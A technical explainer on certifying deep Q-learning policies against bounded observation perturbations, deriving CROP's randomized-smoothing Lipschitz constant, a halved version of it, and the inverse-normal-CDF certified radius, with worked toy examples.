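# Certifying Q-learning policies against state perturbations with randomized smoothing and Lipschitz bounds

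## What does a certified radius promise, and for which agent?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. Many agents use a deep Q-network, a neural network that takes in an observation and estimates, for each available action, the total reward that will follow if the agent takes that action now. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate. Like other neural networks, Q-networks are sensitive to small, deliberately chosen changes in their input, so an attacker who slightly alters the observation can change which action the agent picks.

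A certified radius is a length, computed separately for each observation, with a proof that no change to the observation shorter than this length alters the action. One can obtain such radii by averaging the network's outputs over random Gaussian noise, a technique that Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, borrowed from image classification. The resulting guarantee applies to the averaged agent, not to the original network.

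### The agent and its Q-network

The usual model of the task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $R(s,a)$, a probability distribution $P(s,a)$ over next states, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, and the aim is to find one with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

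An example is CartPole, the smallest environment in Wu and colleagues' experiments. The agent moves a cart left or right to balance a rod on it. The state is a list of four numbers, and the agent earns one point for every time step the rod stays upright.

The Q-function $Q^*(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent can expect to collect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It satisfies

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big],$$

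that is, the reward for this step plus the discounted value of playing as well as possible from the next state $s'$ onwards. A task with a handful of states would allow a table of these values. An Atari game, where each state is a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels, does not, and so a deep Q-network approximates the function instead. Training shrinks the squared difference between the two sides of the equation.

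The greedy policy $\pi(s) = \arg\max_a Q(s,a)$ then takes the action with the highest output. The choice depends only on the order of the outputs, so if the network returns 41.3 for left and 41.2 for right, the cart goes left, just as it would with 41.3 and 5. But in the first case, lowering the output for left by slightly more than 0.1 makes the cart go right.

### The attacker and the radius

The attacker in *CROP* stands between the environment and the network. At every time step, once training is over, it adds a vector $\delta_t$ to the observation, and the Euclidean (or $\ell_2$) length of that vector may not exceed a budget $\varepsilon$. For CartPole this means

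$$\|\delta_t\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_{t,1}^2 + \delta_{t,2}^2 + \delta_{t,3}^2 + \delta_{t,4}^2} \le \varepsilon.$$

The attacker can change the network's input from $s_t$ to $s_t + \delta_t$ but can't tamper with the cart or the rod. The environment computes the reward and the next state from the true state $s_t$ and the agent's action. An attack can therefore affect a step only by changing the action, which is why it is useful to prove that the action stays the same. Wu and colleagues assume the worst possible perturbation at every step, citing Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a defence should hold even against an opponent who knows how it works.

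How much a perturbation of a given length can change an input depends on the input's units. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives an example for images with pixel values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A perturbation of length 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

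At a state $s$, let $\bar\varepsilon(s)$ be the largest budget such that $\pi(s+\delta) = \pi(s)$ for every perturbation $\delta$ within it. A certified radius $r(s)$ is a provable lower bound on $\bar\varepsilon(s)$.

A toy example with invented numbers shows how $\bar\varepsilon(s)$ differs from a certified radius. Suppose that in a Q-network for CartPole, the left output minus the right output equals $3s_3 + 4s_4$. At the observation $(0, 0, 0.02, 0.01)$ this gap is 0.10, so the agent chooses left. The most damaging perturbation points directly against the weight vector $(3,4)$, which has length 5, so a perturbation of length $\ell$ can lower the gap by at most $5\ell$. Reducing the gap to zero therefore takes a length of at least 0.02. The perturbation $(0, 0, -0.012, -0.016)$ has exactly that length and closes the gap, so $\bar\varepsilon(s) = 0.02$. A cruder analysis that could prove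 only 0.015 would still give a valid certified radius, but one that reported 0.03 would be wrong.

A small certified radius may mean that the input is fragile or only that the proof is weak. Cohen and colleagues call methods of this kind conservative because they may fail to certify an input even when no harmful perturbation exists.

The radius also doesn't measure whether the action is good. If the agent would drive the cart the wrong way on a clean observation, the certificate guarantees that it will also do so under any perturbation within the radius. Work on image classifiers addresses this by reporting certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier both labels correctly and certifies to at least a given radius. Time steps in a game have no correct labels, so Wu and colleagues report the share of time steps whose radius reaches a given length, regardless of how good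 the action is.

### Why a proof, when one could test

The alternative to a certified defence is an empirical one, which has withstood the attacks tried on it. The leading example is adversarial training, in which the developer searches for harmful perturbations during training and trains the network on them. If such a network survives a test, this shows only that a specific attack was unable to find a harmful perturbation, as Cohen and colleagues put it, and a better attack may still find one.

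New attacks have repeatedly overturned claims of robustness. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) recounts two cases. Researchers proposed model distillation as a robust defence, and others broke it. Another group argued that adversarial attacks would rarely work in the physical world, because the slightest camera movement rotates and rescales the image, but a later attack survived both changes. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, Wu and colleagues list agents hardened by adversarial training or by penalties that encourage smoother network outputs, as well as several strong attacks designed to get past such defences.

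A certificate covers every perturbation up to the given length, including those that no known attack would find, so new attacks within its stated limits can't break the guarantee. It doesn't guarantee anything outside those limits.

Lecuyer and colleagues gave the first proof that adding noise to the input, until then an empirical defence, guarantees any robustness. They borrowed from differential privacy, a set of techniques for ensuring that a change to one record in a database barely affects the published results, and treated the pixels of an image as the records. Their classifier averages its class scores over many noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues replaced the average with a vote, so that the smoothed classifier returns the class the underlying classifier chooses most often under noise. They named the technique randomized smoothing and proved the largest radius that can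 be guaranteed from the vote shares alone. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, their method certified 49% accuracy against perturbations of length about 0.5. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, raised that figure to 56% by better training. Their paper also contains a short second proof of the radius, which matters more for Q-learning because its central step holds for any function with values between 0 and 1. Q-values that stay within known bounds can be rescaled to that interval, and *CROP*, which appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2022, uses this to apply the proof to them. *CROP* acknowledges that two earlier groups had already certified single actions of a Q-network by analysing the network directly, without noise.

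### Three policies under one name

Smoothing a Q-network produces a new agent, and running that agent on a computer produces another one again.

The base policy is the greedy policy of the network as trained, $\pi(s) = \arg\max_a Q(s,a)$.

The smoothed policy uses, for each action, the exact average of the network's output when Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ lands independently on every input number:

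$$\tilde Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\Delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[Q(s+\Delta,a)\big], \qquad \tilde\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \tilde Q(s,a).$$

Nobody can compute that average exactly for a deep network. In practice, the agent runs the sampled policy, which draws $m$ noise vectors at each step, passes the $m$ noisy observations through the network, averages the outputs and takes the action with the highest average. Wu and colleagues set $m$ to 10,000.

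The certified radius belongs to the smoothed policy. *CROP* states this in its theorem, but its definition of the tolerance $\bar\varepsilon$ refers to a trained network and its policy, so a reader could wrongly apply the radius to the base policy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the network returns 10 for left and 8 for right at the current observation and in a tiny ball around it, and 4 for left and 8 for right everywhere else. Suppose the noise is wide enough that only 1% of draws land in the ball. The base policy goes left, but a perturbation just large enough to leave the ball makes it go right. For the smoothed policy, left is worth $0.01 \times 10 + 0.99 \times 4 = 4.06$ and right is worth 8, so it goes right. It also goes right at every other observation, because moving away from the centre of the ball only lowers the value of left. The smoothed policy therefore tolerates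 perturbations of any size, while the base policy tolerates only minute ones.

How far the base and smoothed policies differ depends on how irregular the network is. In the earlier toy case, where the outputs differed by $3s_3 + 4s_4$, the noise averages to zero, so the two policies coincide. Cohen and colleagues prove the corresponding result for two-class linear classifiers. Deep networks are not linear, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to deploy the smoothed agent and accept its score.

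The sampled policy is much closer to the smoothed one, but the two can still choose different actions. An attacker with a budget just below the radius may be able to make the two highest smoothed values almost equal. The smoothed policy still keeps its action, but averages over finitely many draws can rank the two actions in the wrong order. The classifier of Cohen and colleagues abstains when the vote is close, and they point out that a perturbation slightly smaller than the radius could make it abstain at a high rate. An agent in the middle of an episode has to act, so the sampled policy in *CROP* never abstains and takes the action with the best average, whether or not it can certify that action. Strictly, the guarantee applies to the exact smoothed policy, which no one can run, and the agent in use has it only up to sampling error. In practice, the radius is also estimated from samples,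 so it has a small probability $\alpha$ of being too large.

*CROP* also describes another agent, which is easy to mistake for the sampled policy. This agent adds a single draw of noise to each observation and acts on the noisy copy, with no averaging. *CROP* uses it for some of its bounds on the reward of a whole episode, but the per-step radius does not apply to it.

### Lipschitz constants and the normal CDF

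Computing a radius for the smoothed policy takes some way of limiting how fast its values can change. A function $f$ is Lipschitz continuous with constant $L$ if

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le L\,\|x-y\|_2$$

for every pair of inputs $x$ and $y$. The constant $L$ works like a speed limit: move the input by a distance $d$, and the output moves by at most $Ld$. The toy case already relied on this. The difference between the two outputs had a Lipschitz constant of 5 and a value of 0.10, and $0.10/5$ gave the tolerance of 0.02.

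Finding a usable $L$ is difficult for a deep network. Cohen and colleagues note that provable bounds on the Lipschitz constant of an entire network tend to be very loose when the network is expressive. If the best provable constant in the toy case had been 500, the certified radius would have been 0.0002, a hundredth of the true value. A function that jumps from one value to another has no finite Lipschitz constant. Averaging any base network's outputs over Gaussian noise in its input produces a function that does have one, provided those outputs stay within fixed bounds.

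The other ingredient is the cumulative distribution function (CDF) of the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its value $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a random draw is at most $a$. Half of all draws fall below the mean, so $\Phi(0) = 0.5$. About 84% fall below 1, and about 97.7% fall below 2. The inverse function $\Phi^{-1}$ maps a probability back to a point on the axis. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.84) \approx 1$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.99) \approx 2.33$. Probabilities below one half give negative points, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.16) \approx -1$.

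*CROP* rescales the two highest smoothed Q-values to lie between 0 and 1, applies the inverse normal CDF $\Phi^{-1}$ to each, and multiplies the difference by $\sigma/2$ to get the radius. The same gap between rescaled Q-values therefore gives a larger radius near 0 or 1 than near the middle. Going from 0.50 to 0.60 raises $\Phi^{-1}$ by about 0.25, while going from 0.89 to 0.99 raises it by about 1.1, and $\Phi^{-1}$ grows without limit as its input approaches 1.

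## Why does averaging over Gaussian noise limit how fast Q-values change?

A smoothed Q-value is the average of the network's outputs over a cloud of noisy observations centred on the one the agent received. If an attacker shifts that observation slightly, the cloud shifts with it, but the old and new clouds mostly overlap. The two averages use nearly the same outputs in nearly the same proportions, so they can't differ by much, even if the network's output changes sharply between nearby points.

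Lemma 1 of *CROP* puts a number on this. Suppose the network's outputs all lie between $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$, and write $W = V_{\max} - V_{\min}$ for the width of that range. Then, for every action, the smoothed Q-value is Lipschitz continuous in the observation with constant

$$L = \frac{W}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.80\,\frac{W}{\sigma}.$$

With $W = 10$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the constant is about 80, so a perturbation of length 0.01 changes each smoothed Q-value by at most 0.8.

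### The proof

Let $N$ be the number of values in an observation. Averaging over the noise means integrating over every point $t$ where the noisy observation could land, and weighting the network's output there by the Gaussian density:

$$\tilde Q(s,a) = \int Q(t,a)\, g(t-s)\, dt, \qquad g(x) = \frac{1}{(2\pi\sigma^2)^{N/2}} \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|x\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

The observation $s$ now appears only inside the density. Differentiating with respect to $s$ therefore means differentiating $g$, which is smooth, and leaving the network alone:

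$$\nabla_s \tilde Q(s,a) = \int Q(t,a)\,\frac{t-s}{\sigma^2}\, g(t-s)\, dt = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta\, Q(s+\Delta,a)\big].$$

Statisticians call this identity Stein's lemma. (The appendix of *CROP* has $s-t$ where it should have $t-s$, but this doesn't affect the result because the next step takes absolute values.) The network itself need not be differentiable anywhere. *A multivariate central limit theorem for Lipschitz and smooth test functions* (2018) shows that the Gaussian average of any bounded function has derivatives of every order, provided the function is measurable, a technical condition that neural networks meet.

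The right-hand side measures how strongly the network's output varies with the noise. If the network tends to return higher values when the noise pushes the observation to the right, the smoothed Q-value slopes upward to the right.

To find the steepest possible slope, pick any direction, given by a vector $u$ of length 1. The slope in that direction is

$$u\cdot\nabla_s\tilde Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(u\cdot\Delta)\,Q(s+\Delta,a)\big] \le \frac{W}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|u\cdot\Delta|.$$

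The inequality replaces the network's output with $W$, on the grounds that its absolute value is never larger, which needs a correction given below. What remains is the average size of $u\cdot\Delta$, the component of the noise along one direction. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation in every coordinate looks the same from every direction, so this component is a single normal variable $z$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, and

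$$\mathbb{E}|z| = 2\int_0^\infty \frac{z}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-z^2/(2\sigma^2)}\,dz = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}.$$

Multiplying by $W/\sigma^2$ gives the constant $L$ in the lemma. The slope never exceeds $L$ in any direction, so $L$ is a valid Lipschitz constant.

### Why neither the network nor the input size matters

The proof uses only the fact that the network's outputs stay within a range of width $W$. After the inequality, the network no longer appears in the formula, and only a calculation about noise remains. The number of layers, the weights and the training method therefore make no difference to $L$. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with controlled Lipschitz constants, describes smoothing as a construction that works with any base model as a black box.

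The bound does not depend on the number of inputs because only the noise component along the direction of the attacker's perturbation affects it. An observation has 4 numbers in CartPole and 100,800 in an Atari game, where every pixel has three colour values. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the typical length of the noise vector is about 0.2 in CartPole and about 32 in Atari, but the average size of the component along the perturbation is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$ in both.

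Input size still affects how closely the smoothed values follow the original ones. *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization* (2011) shows that Gaussian averaging can raise a function with Lipschitz constant $L_0$ by up to $L_0\sigma\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of inputs. For a large image, the same $\sigma$ therefore leaves more room for the smoothed policy to choose different actions from the base policy, although the formula for the smoothed values' Lipschitz constant stays the same.

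### Half the constant

Taken literally, the inequality in the proof is false for many Q-networks. If the outputs run from 90 to 100, then $W = 10$, but the absolute value of an output can be 100. Wu and colleagues adapted the proof from Salman and colleagues, where this problem doesn't arise because the function takes values between 0 and 1, so its largest value and the width of its range are both 1.

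The lemma is nevertheless true. The noise averages to zero, so $\mathbb{E}[(u\cdot\Delta)\,c] = 0$ for any constant $c$, and subtracting a constant from every Q-value does not change the slope. Subtracting $V_{\min}$ moves the Q-values into the interval from 0 to $W$, where the inequality holds.

But $V_{\min}$ isn't the best constant to subtract. With the midpoint of the range, $(V_{\min}+V_{\max})/2$, the shifted outputs lie between $-W/2$ and $W/2$, so their absolute value is at most $W/2$. The rest of the proof goes through unchanged and gives

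$$L_{1/2} = \frac{W}{2\sigma^2}\cdot\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} = \frac{W}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.40\,\frac{W}{\sigma},$$

half the constant in Lemma 1.

Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, reach the same constant for classifiers and note that it is half that of Salman and colleagues. They pair each noise vector with its mirror image, which has the same probability but the opposite component along $u$. Only the difference between the outputs at the two points then contributes to the slope, and it is at most $W$. They attribute the improvement to an added assumption that the base classifier is Lipschitz, though they note that the classifier's Lipschitz constant can be arbitrarily large and doesn't enter the bound. Subtracting the midpoint shows that the assumption isn't needed. *Robust MRI Reconstruction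 by Smoothed Unrolling (SMUG)* (2023), which applies smoothing to networks that reconstruct medical images, also gives a bound without this assumption. The bound holds for any bounded function and, for a single output centred on zero, equals $W/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$.

Comparing the noise distribution before and after its centre moves gives the same number. When the centre moves by $d$, the fraction of probability that the old and new distributions don't share is $2\Phi(d/2\sigma) - 1$, which is at most $d/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$. *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization* contains this calculation, which also reduces to a one-dimensional integral. For $\sigma = 0.1$ and $d = 0.02$, the two distributions share 92% of their probability. Only the remaining 8% can change the average, and by at most the full width of the range, $W$, so the smoothed Q-value changes by at most $0.08\,W$, compared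 with $0.16\,W$ using the constant in Lemma 1.

No smaller constant works for every bounded network. For example, if a network returns $V_{\max}$ when the first number in the observation, $s_1$, is positive and $V_{\min}$ otherwise, its smoothed version is $V_{\min} + W\,\Phi(s_1/\sigma)$, which has a slope of exactly $W/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$ at $s_1 = 0$. A network with continuous outputs can't jump like this, but it can have an arbitrarily steep ramp, which brings its smoothed slope arbitrarily close to the limit.

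Improving on the halved constant therefore takes some knowledge of how steep the network is. If the base network has a known Lipschitz constant $L_0$, which one has to obtain from its weights, Delattre and colleagues prove that the smoothed function has a constant of at most

$$L_0\,\operatorname{erf}\!\Big(\frac{W}{2\sqrt{2}\,L_0\,\sigma}\Big),$$

where erf is the error function, a rescaled version of the normal CDF. This never exceeds either $L_0$ or $W/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$. The gain is greatest when those two are equal, where the combined bound is 21% lower than either and the resulting radius about 26% larger. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, they used a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 5. At a radius of 0.25, certified accuracy rose from 28% with the smoothing bound alone to 39% with a combined bound. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized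 Smoothing* (2025) develops the idea further with local Lipschitz constants, which only have to hold near the input in question and so can be smaller.

### From slope to radius

A limit on how fast the smoothed Q-values change immediately gives a certified radius. Let $a_1$ be the action with the highest smoothed Q-value, $a_2$ the runner-up, and $G$ the action gap between them. In the worst case, a perturbation of length $d$ lowers the value of $a_1$ by $Ld$ and raises the value of $a_2$ by $Ld$. The order can't reverse while $2Ld < G$, so the agent keeps its action for every perturbation shorter than

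$$r_{\text{lin}} = \frac{G}{2L}.$$

The other actions start no higher than $a_2$ and rise no faster, so they can't overtake $a_1$ within this distance either.

Brau and colleagues give a similar rule with $\sqrt{2}$ in place of 2. Their $L$ limits how fast the whole vector of outputs can change, so two outputs can't both change at the maximum rate at once. Lemma 1 limits each action separately, so it doesn't rule out two smoothed Q-values moving in opposite directions, each at the maximum rate.

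Substituting the two constants gives

$$r_{\text{lin}} \approx 0.63\,\sigma\,\frac{G}{W} \quad\text{(Lemma 1)}, \qquad r_{\text{lin}} \approx 1.25\,\sigma\,\frac{G}{W} \quad\text{(halved constant)}.$$

If $\sigma = 0.1$ and the action gap is 15% of the range, Lemma 1 certifies a radius of 0.0094, and the halved constant certifies 0.0188. The agent, noise and observation are the same in both cases, so the larger radius comes only from the improved proof.

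The radius depends on the ratio $G/W$, so multiplying all the Q-values by ten does not change the radius. Using a wider range than necessary makes it smaller. If the outputs span 10 points but the calculation uses $W = 20$, the radius is half what it would be with $W = 10$.

A tighter range for the difference between two actions' Q-values would also help. Suppose each Q-value ranges over 10 points, but one could prove that the Q-values for left and right never differ by more than 2 at the same observation. Their difference would then lie between $-2$ and 2, a range of width 4. Applying the halved constant directly to this difference limits its slope to $4/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, whereas treating the two Q-values separately allows $20/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, so the radius would be five times as large. *CROP* uses only the range of the individual Q-values, so its certificates can't benefit from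 this tighter range.

The radius is proportional to $\sigma$, but Wu and colleagues note that more noise also shrinks the action gap, so adding noise does not always help. An invented network with a single input number shows the trade-off. Its output for left is 1 within a distance of 0.1 from the current observation and 0 elsewhere, its output for right is 0.3 everywhere, and $W = 1$.

| $\sigma$ | Smoothed value of left | Action gap | Radius (halved constant) |
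|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.041 |
| 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.048 |
| 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.021 |

When $\sigma$ exceeds about 0.26, the smoothed value of left falls below 0.3 and the smoothed policy goes right. Of the three noise levels in the table, the middle one gives the largest radius, because $\sigma = 0.05$ smooths too little and $\sigma = 0.20$ averages away most of the gap.

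Even with the halved constant, the linear radius can't exceed $1.25\,\sigma$, because the action gap can't exceed the range. The radius that *CROP* computes uses the inverse normal CDF and has no such ceiling. It rests on a separate lemma, so the unnecessary factor of two in Lemma 1 doesn't shrink the per-step radii in the paper. Salman and colleagues remark that the linear radius and the sharper one agree for small gaps. With the constant they prove, the linear radius for small gaps is only half the sharper one, even for values near the middle of the range, where the sharper one is smallest. Halving the constant makes the two agree there.

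The larger constant does weaken other results. Wu and colleagues use the same argument to bound how fast an agent's smoothed total reward can change. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025), which trains agents to have larger certified radii, adopts their factor $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ for this bound. It uses the factor to derive a radius for the whole episode, which it describes as loosely certified. Halving the constant would double that radius without changing the agent.

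### The averaged network and the true Q-function

Lemma 1 describes only how the averaged network responds to its input. Whether neighbouring states really lead to similar amounts of reward depends on the environment.

Several papers give conditions under which the true values change gradually. *DeepMDP* (2019), which learns simplified models of an environment, shows that the value of the optimal policy has a Lipschitz constant of $K_R/(1-\gamma K_P)$. Here $K_R$ limits how fast the reward changes with the state, and $K_P$ limits how far apart two nearby states can drift in one step. The result requires $K_P < 1/\gamma$. With $K_R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, $K_P = 1$ gives a constant of 100, but $K_P = 1.02$ breaks the condition, so the formula gives no bound.

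*Adaptive Discretization for Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces* (2019) proves that, for episodes of fixed length, the optimal Q-function is Lipschitz whenever the rewards and transition probabilities are. The Q-function's Lipschitz constant can grow with episode length. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) considers the value of a given policy and also assumes that the policy's choice of actions changes gradually with the state. A greedy policy with a few discrete actions generally violates that assumption because it switches abruptly between them.

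Smoothing needs none of these conditions, since the developer chooses $\sigma$ and the resulting bound holds for any environment. But smoothing can hide real differences between states. Suppose a step to the left is safe at one position, but slightly further along it takes the agent over a ledge and ends the game. The true Q-value of going left drops sharply between the two positions, and an accurate network would reproduce the drop. Near the ledge, the smoothed Q-value mixes outputs from both sides, so it changes gradually instead. The smoothed policy may then step left at a position where that step ends the game, even if the base policy would not.

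## How does the inverse normal CDF turn Q-values into a radius?

The linear radius depends only on the gap between the smoothed Q-values of the two best actions, not on where they lie in the value range. But a smoothed Q-value close to $V_{\max}$ changes little under a small perturbation. The average can be that high only if the network returns nearly $V_{\max}$ for almost every noisy observation, and a small shift in the noise distribution leaves most of those observations about as likely as before.

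Theorem 1 of *CROP* turns this into a larger radius. Rescale each smoothed Q-value to lie between 0 and 1,

$$p(s,a) = \frac{\tilde Q(s,a) - V_{\min}}{W},$$

and write $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the normalised values of the best action $a_1$ and the runner-up $a_2$. The certified radius is

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big).$$

For $p_1 = 0.70$, $p_2 = 0.55$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the two inverse CDF values are 0.524 and 0.126, so $r = 0.05 \times 0.399 = 0.0199$.

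### A value read as a distance

The formula is easiest to understand for a network whose output for some action is a single step: $V_{\max}$ on one side of a flat boundary and $V_{\min}$ on the other. Place the observation on the high side, at distance $d$ from the boundary. Only the noise component perpendicular to the boundary can carry a noisy copy across it, and that component is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. A fraction $\Phi(d/\sigma)$ of the draws therefore stays on the high side, which makes the normalised value $p = \Phi(d/\sigma)$. Solving for the distance gives

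$$d = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$, a normalised value of 0.84 means the observation is about 0.1 from the boundary, and a value of 0.16 means it is about 0.1 past the boundary, on the low side.

For this network, $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is a signed distance, so moving the observation changes it by at most the length of the move. Salman and colleagues prove in their Lemma 2 that the same limit holds for every function with values between 0 and 1. Therefore $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ always has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and a perturbation can't change any network's smoothed value more than it can change a step's.

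### Proof that the step is the worst case

Fix an action and let $h = (Q - V_{\min})/W$ be the network's normalised output for it, before smoothing. Then $h$ lies between 0 and 1, and $p(s) = \mathbb{E}[h(s+\Delta)]$. Write $\eta(s) = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p(s))$, and let $\varphi$ be the standard normal density, which is the derivative of $\Phi$. By the chain rule, the slope of $\eta$ in a direction $u$ of length 1 is

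$$u\cdot\nabla\eta(s) = \frac{\sigma\; u\cdot\nabla p(s)}{\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p(s))\big)}.$$

The identity behind Lemma 1 gives the slope of $p$ as an average over noise. With $Z = (u\cdot\Delta)/\sigma$, which is a standard normal variable, it reads

$$u\cdot\nabla p(s) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Z\,h(s+\Delta)\big].$$

It remains to prove that $\mathbb{E}[Z h] \le \varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))$, because the slope of $\eta$ is then at most 1.

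The proof of Lemma 1 used only the range of the outputs. This one also uses their average, $p$. One can think of $p$ as a budget that $h$ spends over the noise draws, with at most 1 on each draw. The quantity $\mathbb{E}[Zh]$ is largest when the whole budget goes to the draws with the highest $Z$. The best $h$ is therefore

$$h^* = 1 \text{ if } Z \ge c, \qquad h^* = 0 \text{ otherwise}, \qquad c = -\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

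With this $c$, the probability that $Z \ge c$ is $p$, so $h^*$ uses exactly the budget. The observations where $h^*$ equals 1 form a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary), so $h^*$ is again the single step.

To check that no other $h$ does better, look at the product $(Z-c)(h^*-h)$. When $Z$ is above $c$, $h^*$ is 1 and neither factor is negative. When $Z$ is below $c$, $h^*$ is 0 and neither factor is positive. The product is therefore never negative, and averaging it over the noise gives

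$$\mathbb{E}[Zh^*] - \mathbb{E}[Zh] \;\ge\; c\,\big(\mathbb{E}[h^*] - \mathbb{E}[h]\big) = c\,(p-p) = 0.$$

Salman and colleagues argue by contradiction instead: if a different function were the best one, shifting some of its output from draws with low $Z$ to draws with high $Z$ would improve it. The maximum itself is a one-line integral,

$$\mathbb{E}[Zh^*] = \int_c^\infty z\,\varphi(z)\,dz = \varphi(c) = \varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)\big).$$

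The slope of $\eta$ therefore never exceeds 1 in any direction, so $\eta$ changes by at most $\|\delta\|_2$ along the straight line from $s$ to $s+\delta$. This proves the lemma except when the normalised value is 0 or 1, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is infinite. A normalised value can equal 1 only if the network returns $V_{\max}$ at almost every input. The smoothed value is then the same everywhere, so no perturbation can change it. The same reasoning applies to 0.

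The normal CDF appears in the formula because it gives the probability that a Gaussian sample falls on one side of a flat boundary.

*Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) states the lemma as a limit of $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))/\sigma$ on the slope of the smoothed function itself, for noise of size $\sigma$. At $p = 0.5$ the limit is $0.399/\sigma$, which matches the halved constant. It falls to $0.348/\sigma$ at $p = 0.7$ and $0.027/\sigma$ at $p = 0.99$. A smoothed Q-value at 99% of its range can therefore initially fall at most about a fifteenth as fast as one at the midpoint can.

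Before *CROP*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, had already extended this analysis to averaged scores with any known range. In the notation for Q-values, their bound says that a perturbation of length $d$ leaves the smoothed value at or above

$$V_{\min} + W\,\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma\big).$$

If Q-values lie between 0 and 10, the smoothed value is 9.9, $\sigma = 0.1$ and the perturbation has length 0.02, the inverse normal CDF bound guarantees that the smoothed value stays at or above 9.83, whereas the halved Lipschitz constant guarantees only 9.10.

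### From one action to all of them

Suppose a perturbation $\delta$ makes some action $b$ draw level with $a_1$ or overtake it. Write $\eta_1$ and $\eta_b$ for the two actions' values on the distance scale. The lemma limits how far $\eta_1$ can fall and how far $\eta_b$ can rise, and since $\Phi^{-1}$ is increasing, the action with the higher Q-value also has the higher $\eta$. Together these facts give

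$$\eta_1(s) - \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \eta_1(s+\delta) \;\le\; \eta_b(s+\delta) \;\le\; \eta_b(s) + \|\delta\|_2,$$

and comparing the two ends gives

$$\|\delta\|_2 \ge \tfrac12\big(\eta_1(s) - \eta_b(s)\big).$$

When $b$ is the runner-up, the right-hand side equals $r$. Any other action starts with a value no higher than the runner-up's, so it needs a perturbation at least as long. A perturbation shorter than $r$ therefore can't bring any other action level with $a_1$, however many actions there are.

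The middle inequality requires the same $V_{\min}$ and $W$ for every action. If each action had its own range, an action with a lower Q-value could have a higher normalised value, and the formula would no longer apply as it stands.

*CROP* states that the action also survives a perturbation of length exactly $r$, but its proof doesn't cover that case, because two actions can tie at that length. The corresponding theorem by Cohen and colleagues covers only perturbations strictly shorter than the radius. The difference affects the statement of the theorem but has no practical importance.

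### No larger radius follows from the averages alone

Each application of the lemma allows for the worst possible network. The two worst cases can occur together, in the same network and for the same perturbation. Choose a direction $u$ and let $x$ be the position of an input along $u$, measured from the current observation. Let the network return

- for $a_1$: $V_{\max}$ when $x \le \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_1)$, and $V_{\min}$ beyond;
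- for $a_2$: $V_{\max}$ when $x \ge -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_2)$, and $V_{\min}$ before.

Any other action can return a constant equal to its own smoothed value. At the current observation the smoothed values are then exactly the ones that went into the formula. Moving a distance $\ell$ along $u$ changes the first two to

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \ell/\sigma\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_2) + \ell/\sigma\big),$$

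which are equal when $\ell = r$. In the example with 0.70 and 0.55, both values reach 0.627 at a distance of 0.0199, and slightly further on the agent switches to $a_2$. A method that sees only the averages and the range can't rule this network out, so it can't certify more than $r$. With steep ramps in place of the steps, a network with continuous outputs comes arbitrarily close to this.

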